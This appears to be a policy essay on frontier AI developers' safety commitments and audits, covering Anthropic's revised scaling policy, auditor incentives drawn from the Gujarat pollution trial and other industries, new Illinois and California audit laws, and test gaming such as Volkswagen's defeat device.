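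Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic also decides which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to know.

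### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might find it impossible to meet the requirements for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security services.

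These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the most careless developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It also considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Such loose definitions would have been gaming in the sense used here, and dropping the promise openly was more honest.

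Critics thought Anthropic had presented the old promise as firmer than it was. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant "only if others do the same", it could have said so. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

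The fullest assessment is *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Their view was rather negative at first but became more favourable. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that competitors would use it as an excuse. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they saw that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

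In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund valued both but noted that the company still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy, the power to ask for more reviews.

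By the test set out earlier, this was a weakening with a partial replacement. Anthropic had new evidence that its tests were inconclusive and that some safeguards were out of reach. But a hostile political climate is evidence about what competitors will do, and doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The replacement is information, which helps only if someone who reads an alarming report can act on it. Williams and Freund argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. They also suggested promises that would cost the company little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

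### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's old pledge already included an exception. A footnote to version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic widened the exception in 2024.

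OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It reasoned that the risks depend on what other developers release as well as on its own models.

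Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticised Anthropic's clause that same month. He found it understandable given the competition, but thought it made safety decisions reactive and strategic, and that governments should make those decisions instead of competing companies. His objection applies to OpenAI's clause too. OpenAI's conditions make its clause stricter than Anthropic's, but they don't stop companies from gradually weakening their protections. If a careless company releases a dangerous model, a second company can lower its protections to slightly above the first's, and a third can lower its own to slightly above the second's. Each can truthfully claim to be more careful than the rival it is responding to, even though all of them end up with protections close to the weakest company's.

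### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

A developer can also keep its promise while changing the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic's definitions of two of its most serious thresholds went through several versions in fourteen months. The last row of the table comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Automated AI research | Advanced chemical and biological weapons |
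|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | The model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A higher threshold covered a doubling of the pace of AI progress. | The model could bring a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to a world-class state weapons programme. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. | The model could significantly help actors such as a moderately resourced team with experts to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. |
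| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. | The model could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could make a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19. |

The timing of the first change looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. A complete rewrite presumably took longer than two weeks, so the announcement probably didn't prompt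 it. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same questions, but as Williams and Freund point out, the company no longer promises the written explanation.

The higher threshold also became harder for an outsider to check. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more computation, had grown about 35-fold a year. Doubling that pace meant growth of 35 × 35 in one year, which the company rounded to about 1,000. Outsiders could at least dispute those published figures. Version 3.4 instead compares progress with the pace Anthropic would expect and with the fastest sustained pace seen over at least three generations of models, both without significant help from AI. Someone then has to judge whether automation plausibly caused the difference. AI could also cross the threshold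 by replacing the whole research staff, which is easier to picture than a change in pace but far more demanding than replacing one beginner.

Anthropic introduced the new weapons threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". Its documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The change went beyond clarification, because a model probably has to do more to cross the new threshold. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would arguably meet the old standard of significant help, but it wouldn't meet the new one of replacing a leading specialist. However, the new version covers somewhat less damaging weapons, and parts of it are easier to test than what it replaced. It also spells out what a well-resourced team is, giving the example of millions of dollars and recent PhDs from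 top programmes.

Smaller changes show the same pressure. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that short intervals led to rushed tests. That may well be right, but a three-day delay is weak evidence for a three-month extension. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic excluded employees with ongoing access to model weights from the threats the standard had to stop. It argued that the relevant dangers came more from many people misusing a model than from a single theft.

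### Promises that nobody can fail

Anthropic could tell that it was three days late because the rule included a number, but many of the commitments developers make don't. Ayobami's example is Meta's framework, which rates a model's risk as "high" if it gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe and "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one. Two companies could test equally capable models and rate them differently under these definitions. He proposed listing concrete feats for each level, such as enabling a research team to work more than twice as fast as an unassisted one, and placing a model at that level if it can do any one of them.

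Some promises specify an activity but not a result. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to have people try to break its safeguards and to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently. According to a footnote, this did not fix the number of hours, the level of access or the "pass-fail criteria". One of the company's safety goals for 2026 was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and by 2 April it had launched them and counted the goal as achieved. It could have met that goal without improving security, though it did replace the goal with more detailed ones. Its yearly outside review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

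Khan argued that yearly audits under OpenAI's proposed federal framework wouldn't fix this, because they would check whether a company followed its own document but not whether its report was complete or its deletions were justified. She wanted a fixed list of required contents, an unredacted copy for the regulator and someone to settle disputes over deletions. She also noted that the proposal did not define "severe risk", although its testing, whistleblowing and liability rules all depend on the term.

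Developers have a real argument for vagueness. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or block harmless models, and that its best tests changed often. That is a good reason to replace tests regularly, but not to leave the current test without a pass mark.

### One commitment rewritten

Anthropic promises that its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse will include classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. The promise is one of Anthropic's firmest because it applies whatever competitors do and has a baseline. But an outsider couldn't show that Anthropic had broken it, because Anthropic names no way to measure robustness. The rewritten commitment below uses invented numbers.

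| Element | Anthropic's commitment | Rewritten commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Robust", with no method given | Number of 400 weapons questions for which testers obtain a usable answer in 500 hours |
| Tester | Not specified | An outside laboratory that writes the questions and keeps them secret |
| Timing | "Over time", with updates in risk reports | Before each release and every six months afterwards |
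| Failure | Not specified | More than 28 usable answers, when the first classifiers allowed 20 |
| Consequence | Not specified | The laboratory publishes the count within 14 days; Anthropic suspends general access within three days of a failure until the model passes |
| Changes | The board approves them and Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect | The same, but a looser limit applies only to models whose testing starts at least six months later |

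The limit is 28 instead of 20 because luck affects the count. Suppose the new classifiers really are as good as the old ones, and testers have a 5% chance of getting past them on each question. They would still obtain more than 20 usable answers about 44% of the time, so a limit of 20 would often punish a company that had kept its promise. With a limit of 28, that happens only about 3% of the time. A system that let through twice as many answers, 10%, would pass only about 2% of the time. (This treats the questions as independent. In practice one good trick may work on many of them, so the laboratory would need a wider variety of questions or a larger margin.)

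A reader would need no technical knowledge to find a breach. A count above 28, a missing report or a model still on general sale four days after a failure would each be one. The laboratory would have to replace the questions regularly, because otherwise Anthropic could train its classifiers on old ones. Each new set would require testing the original classifiers again to reset the baseline.

Passing wouldn't prove that the model was safe. Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections against attackers who keep adapting, and this version requires only a result on a known date, not that guarantee. The more serious drawback is that a sound product might come off the market because of an unlucky test. A quick retest with new questions would reduce that risk, provided the company couldn't keep retesting until it passed.

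Developers have little reason to volunteer for this, because the state laws' fines make a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Legislators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every framework to cover the six elements in the table, while letting each developer set its own numbers. A company could still choose a lenient limit, but it would have to publish that limit for customers and competitors to see.

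## Choosing and paying the auditor

A measurable safety commitment is useful only if whoever measures it reports the result honestly. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, which gives the auditor a reason to hide bad news. Legislators usually turn to outside auditors because they assume an outsider has no such reason.

### How an honest report can cost an auditor money

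Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor makes a profit of $600,000 a year from one AI developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, so the client is worth $3 million. A critical report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, an expected cost of $1.5 million. A falsely clean report costs nothing unless someone finds out, in which case the auditor loses its whole business, worth $12 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the false report has an expected cost of $1.2 million and is the cheaper choice. At 20%, its expected cost rises to $2.4 million, and the critical report becomes cheaper.

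If the state picked the auditor instead of the developer doing so, the auditor would no longer risk losing the contract by writing a critical report, and even a small chance of being caught in a dishonest one would give it reason to be honest.

Few auditors would ever do this calculation. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether to ask for one more document or whether a gap is serious enough to mention.

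Competition between auditors can add to the pressure to be lenient. An audit is for the public's benefit, but the company picks the auditor and may want a quick report with no bad news in it, in which case strict auditors lose work to lenient ones.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of these ideas took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the regulator.

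The scheme required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

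The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233. They assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. Auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

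Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84% of readings within the limits and the colleges found 56%, which means the auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of the violations.

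The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Most of the bias in Gujarat disappeared when the incentives changed, although psychologists had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

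Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audit visits and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of ordering closures or cutting off power and water for most plants at more than ten times the limit, but seldom for plants slightly over it.

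The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat measurements. They also warned that two years is a short time, and that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300.

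The comparison with AI is good on incentives but weaker on measurement. A college could put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the auditor's. An AI auditor mostly judges whether a company's procedures are adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. Someone could still check a sample of the work by rerunning tests or asking a second team to read the same evidence, but it would be harder to base an accuracy bonus on the result.

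### Emissions tests in New York and Chile

In New York State, drivers take their cars to a private garage for a yearly emissions test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so instead of charging less, a garage could attract customers by illegally passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, and repairs on an ordinary car could be worth more than $2,000 a year to the garage.

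Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by somewhat less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only 7% of cars failed, so each new competitor led garages to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Garages were not placed at random, and busy areas may differ in other ways. But garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when competitors were nearby. The effect was also larger for older cars, whose results were easier to fake. Competition increased leniency most at newly opened garages.

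In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 more. But it lacked a safeguard against drivers choosing their own inspectors.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that misreporting appeared in Chile as soon as vehicle inspectors had to compete for customers. Giving one company in each area the exclusive right to inspect lowered approval rates and produced lasting cuts in emissions without making the service worse. Companies could still compete for that right beforehand. For AI, this suggests making auditors compete for a government appointment rather than for developers' business.

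An auditor with three or four frontier developers as clients could lose a quarter or more of its income over a single unfavorable report, whereas a garage that fails a car at inspection risks losing one customer among thousands.

### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

European makers of medical devices choose and pay a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010,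 after women around the world had received several hundred thousand PIP implants.

The fee need not have influenced TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it. Even an honest auditor will miss a fraud if it sees only what the client has prepared for the visit. The missing safeguard was an unannounced check of PIP's purchase records and product. The court held that EU law imposed no general duty to make such checks unless there were warning signs. The later Medical Device Regulation requires at least one unannounced visit every five years.

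The assessors of the Boeing 737 MAX worked for its manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify new aircraft, but it lets employees of large manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work. The 737 MAX's new flight software could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

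An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software to assess it independently. House investigators later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. The process lacked assessors whose careers didn't depend on Boeing and an FAA team that knew enough to examine the most dangerous system itself. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

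Boeing's case is a useful warning for AI because the FAA had a good reason to delegate. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than the government did, just as AI developers understand their models better than any regulator does today. But as a regulator relies more on a company's knowledge, it becomes less able to notice when the company leaves something out.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

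Under SB 315, a developer that newly becomes large enough to need the yearly audit gets 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Levi and colleagues. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the audit fee must be the only financial tie between the auditor and the developer and can't depend on the results. Read strictly, this would also stop the auditor from selling advice to the developer.

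The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Wilson Sonsini notes that this includes unredacted versions of documents published with redactions.

These rules prevent a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Auditors in Gujarat faced the same threat under the usual system, and they hid most violations even though that system had qualification requirements and the power to strike auditors off. Auditors in Illinois will probably be better known than those in Gujarat and have more to lose from a scandal, and a frontier developer can easily afford the full cost of the work. But the Illinois law lacks the parts of the trial that most directly changed auditors' incentives.

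The audit's scope is also open to dispute. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, while Latham & Watkins describes an audit of compliance with all of the Act's requirements. If a developer follows its framework but fails to report a serious incident to the state, an auditor working to the narrow reading might never look for the missing report. A developer that can choose between auditors can pick one who uses that reading.

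Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but few exist for frontier AI. One auditor could spend two weeks reading documents and interviewing the compliance staff, and another could spend three months rerunning the developer's tests. Both could plausibly claim to have met the requirement, and the first would charge much less.

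The public will learn only part of the result. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that writes its own summary will choose the gentlest accurate wording. Having the auditor write or approve the summary would cost almost nothing.

### California's designated auditors

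California dropped a mandatory audit from its frontier law but has since started setting up a system for designating and registering auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate as experts in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

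California's SB 813 provides for outside assessments of AI safety risks but doesn't require developers to hire the organisations that conduct them, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This makes the law more modest than the "first-in-the-nation framework" described in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organisations and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal must include conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

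As in Illinois, the developer may pay its assessor if the fee doesn't depend on the outcome. Each designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The report doesn't have to include what it found at any developer, so the state may not notice if an assessor never finds anything wrong. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which gives the assessed companies a say in the standards for their assessors. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and the groups will also include safety experts, but the agency will need to consider who benefits from each suggestion.

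Illinois requires its developers to undergo an audit but has no public body that can remove bad auditors. California will have such a body but does not require audits. Illinois could require its developers to use auditors that California has designated, or set up its own equivalent designation.

### The private-governance idea behind SB 813

SB 813 was originally much closer to a certification scheme. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the early version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to treat it as decisive. Legislators also narrowed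 what counts as an audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers only the internal controls needed to comply with state law.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI policy organisation, as the source of the bill. Dean Ball, then a fellow there, had set out a similar plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. He argued that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that it makes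 sense to try several approaches to governing AI because nobody yet knows which works best.

That argument for experimentation is good, but developers would choose which experiment to join. They might choose a body because it had a cleverer method or because it asked fewer questions. Protection from lawsuits would make the problem worse. A certificate that could save a company hundreds of millions of dollars is worth far more than what the New York garages were selling, so developers would have more reason to shop around than the garages' customers did.

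Ball recognised the danger and included safeguards against a "race to the bottom". For these to work, the government would have to know how strict each body is, which means repeating some of its assessments. The government could also authorise three bodies with different methods, assign developers among them instead of letting developers choose, and compare the bodies' findings after a few years.

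### Levels of assurance

When someone announces that a developer has passed an audit, the public can't tell how thorough the audit was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show this. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses one system. They describe this as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor gets more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole.

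The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. No frontier audit can do that today, so a clean report may still miss such deception. PIP's auditor would have needed something like the fourth level, even though it was inspecting far simpler products.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the insides of models, training records, decisions about computing resources and interviews with staff, with more access for higher levels of assurance. They also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, since a finding about a model can become misleading within weeks. By that standard, Illinois's yearly report would have been out of date for most of the year.

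The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. But it does not recommend that developers stop paying their auditors, and says only that other payment models "should also be urgently explored". Several of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models or could sell audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits, although the oversight they propose would apply to organisations like their own.

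The table sets these arrangements beside the system that worked in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Auditor's access | Who sees the report | Who inspects the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer; fee can't depend on results | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Developer; the public gets a high-level summary | No dedicated inspector |
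| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay market rates; fee can't depend on results | SB 813 grants no right of access | SB 813 requires a yearly report on methods and funding, not on findings | State agency, which can remove a designation |
| Ball's proposal | Developer, from bodies the government has authorised | Presumably the developer, since bodies compete on cost | Depends on each body's methods | Developer gets a certificate that limits its liability | Government |
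| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, under standard terms that prevent shopping | Open; alternatives to payment by the developer need study | Confidential records, model internals and staff, depending on the level | Board and executives, sometimes regulators; the public may get a shortened version | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central fund, at a flat rate | Plant visits with measurements | Plant and regulator | Engineering colleges, by repeating 20% of readings |

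In every AI arrangement, the developer has at least some choice of auditor. None of these arrangements involves routinely repeating a sample of the auditor's work, which is the part of the Gujarat system most likely to expose a lenient auditor.

### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have sensible reasons for wanting to choose their own auditors. Few people can assess a frontier model, and the developer is well placed to know who they are. An auditor will see trade secrets and security details, so a careless firm could cause the theft that the safety framework is meant to prevent. An auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works, and if the auditor changed every year, each new one would have to start again. A state agency might also take so long to assign an auditor that the audit would be late.

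Deciding which auditors are qualified is separate from deciding who does a particular audit, which weakens the argument from expertise. The Gujarat regulator certified the auditors, and the trial assigned plants only to certified firms. The same firms then produced much more honest reports. Illinois could likewise assign auditors from a list of qualified firms, and developers could help it write the technical requirements.

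Speed wasn't a problem in Gujarat either. In the first year, 70% of plants with assigned auditors submitted a report, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%, and neither year's difference was statistically significant. More auditors volunteered than the trial could use, probably because it paid well, so an AI scheme would also need to pay well. But an AI audit takes much longer than a day's visit to a textile plant, and a late assignment could still delay it.

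Security concerns and the time an auditor needs to learn the company are better objections to assigning auditors, but they justify limits on the assignment rather than letting developers choose freely. A state could draw two names and let the developer strike one, or let the developer reject an auditor for a stated reason such as ties to a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year where, as in finance, getting to know a client takes time. A four-year term would let an auditor learn the company, and the developer couldn't end it early because of a bad report.

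The shortage of auditors is the hardest objection to answer. If only two firms are qualified, choosing between them at random achieves little. But in such a small market, a developer can't easily threaten to go elsewhere. Established firms also have reputations to protect, and a developer whose customers or insurers want a credible audit may prefer a strict one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they doubted that reputation was enough, since American financial auditing and credit rating had gone wrong even though each had only a few large firms.

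The shortage of auditors may also be temporary, which brings a different risk. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Many of the auditors competing for the first contracts will therefore be new firms without clients. In New York, the newest garages were the most lenient with their customers when competitors were nearby. A state that plans to rely on competition to increase the supply of auditors should start repeating some of their audits in the first year, before lenient firms have many satisfied clients.

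Letting developers choose their auditor makes more sense when the audit is voluntary. A company that can decline an audit may do so if the state picks the auditor, and an auditor chosen by the company can still find real problems. That is a fair defence of California's approach for now. It doesn't apply in Illinois, where developers must be audited whoever carries out the audit.

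## When the tested product differs from the one in use

Even an auditor with no reason to flatter the company can report a misleading result, because the product it tests may differ from the one people use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a carmaker could cut a car's official fuel consumption by 10% either by fitting a better engine for €400 a car or by preparing the test car more carefully for €20 a car. If it spends the €400 and its competitors spend the €20, it has to charge more for a car with the same rating. Preparing a car for the test gets easier as the test becomes more predictable. Economists call this problem Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

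A gap between a test and real use can come from fraud, legal optimisation or an honest mismatch. Fraud means breaking the rules, for example by building a product that behaves differently when it detects a test. Legal optimisation means using the freedom the test rules allow. An honest mismatch arises when the test's designers guessed wrongly about how customers would use the product. Vehicle emissions provide well-measured examples of all three.

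### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an official emissions test. The violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists some of the clues the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. During a test, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road it ran them less effectively and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

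American regulators did check cars after they went on sale. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers had to retest their cars after production, and that the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither form of testing revealed anything wrong. Testing more cars would probably not have helped, because the software would have recognised the same procedure each time.

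Outsiders made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, was following up reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in use. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on the road. Some of the results were far above the American limits. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a recall would fix it, then admitted the truth in September 2015 after regulators demanded an explanation. It later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of other settlements.

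The BMW met its emissions targets in the university's tests, so Volkswagen could hardly argue that the rule was impossible to follow. The trick was not new either. The EPA had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen itself of using one in 1973.

### Legal tricks in European fuel tests

European carmakers improved their fuel ratings mostly by exploiting loose test rules. The laboratory test had existed for about a decade before the EU announced carbon dioxide limits based on it in 2007. The limits gave carmakers a much stronger financial reason to score well on the same test, because they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their fleets unchanged.

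Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel ratings with their actual fuel use, using records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers entered their mileage each time they refuelled, which let the researchers calculate consumption from 24 million refuellings by 266,000 drivers. The oldest cars used about 12% more fuel than their official rating, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. The gap grew at every carmaker they examined, and they estimated that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the rules arrived was false.

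Carmakers could tape over the test car's seams, over-inflate its tyres and remove optional equipment to make it lighter. They could also tune an engine to the exact series of speeds in the test. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them.

Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven wastefully, and many mistyped their mileage. These problems don't explain why the gap grew unless they also got much worse over time. By 2014 the gap had grown by 34 to 46 percentage points across five methods of calculation. But the limits applied to the whole industry at once, so there were no unregulated carmakers for comparison, and the case for gaming depends heavily on the timing.

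Customers may not complain about this kind of gaming. In simulations, Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers usually gained from it overall, even when it fooled them, because carmakers that avoided the cost of real improvements charged lower prices. The extra emissions harmed the wider public.

The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, which clearly helped narrow the gap. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap at about 37% for cars registered in 2016 under the old test. In drivers' fuel logs, it was about 8% for cars tested under the new procedure in 2018, but 14% for those registered in 2022. Carmakers seem to have started learning how to do well on the new test too.

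### Plug-in hybrids and wrong assumptions

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery or on fuel, so its official emissions rating depends on an assumption about how much of their driving people do on electricity. If the assumed share is 80% but the real share is 30%, drivers burn fuel over 70% of the distance instead of 20%, and emissions are about 3.5 times the official figure even if the carmaker has followed every rule.

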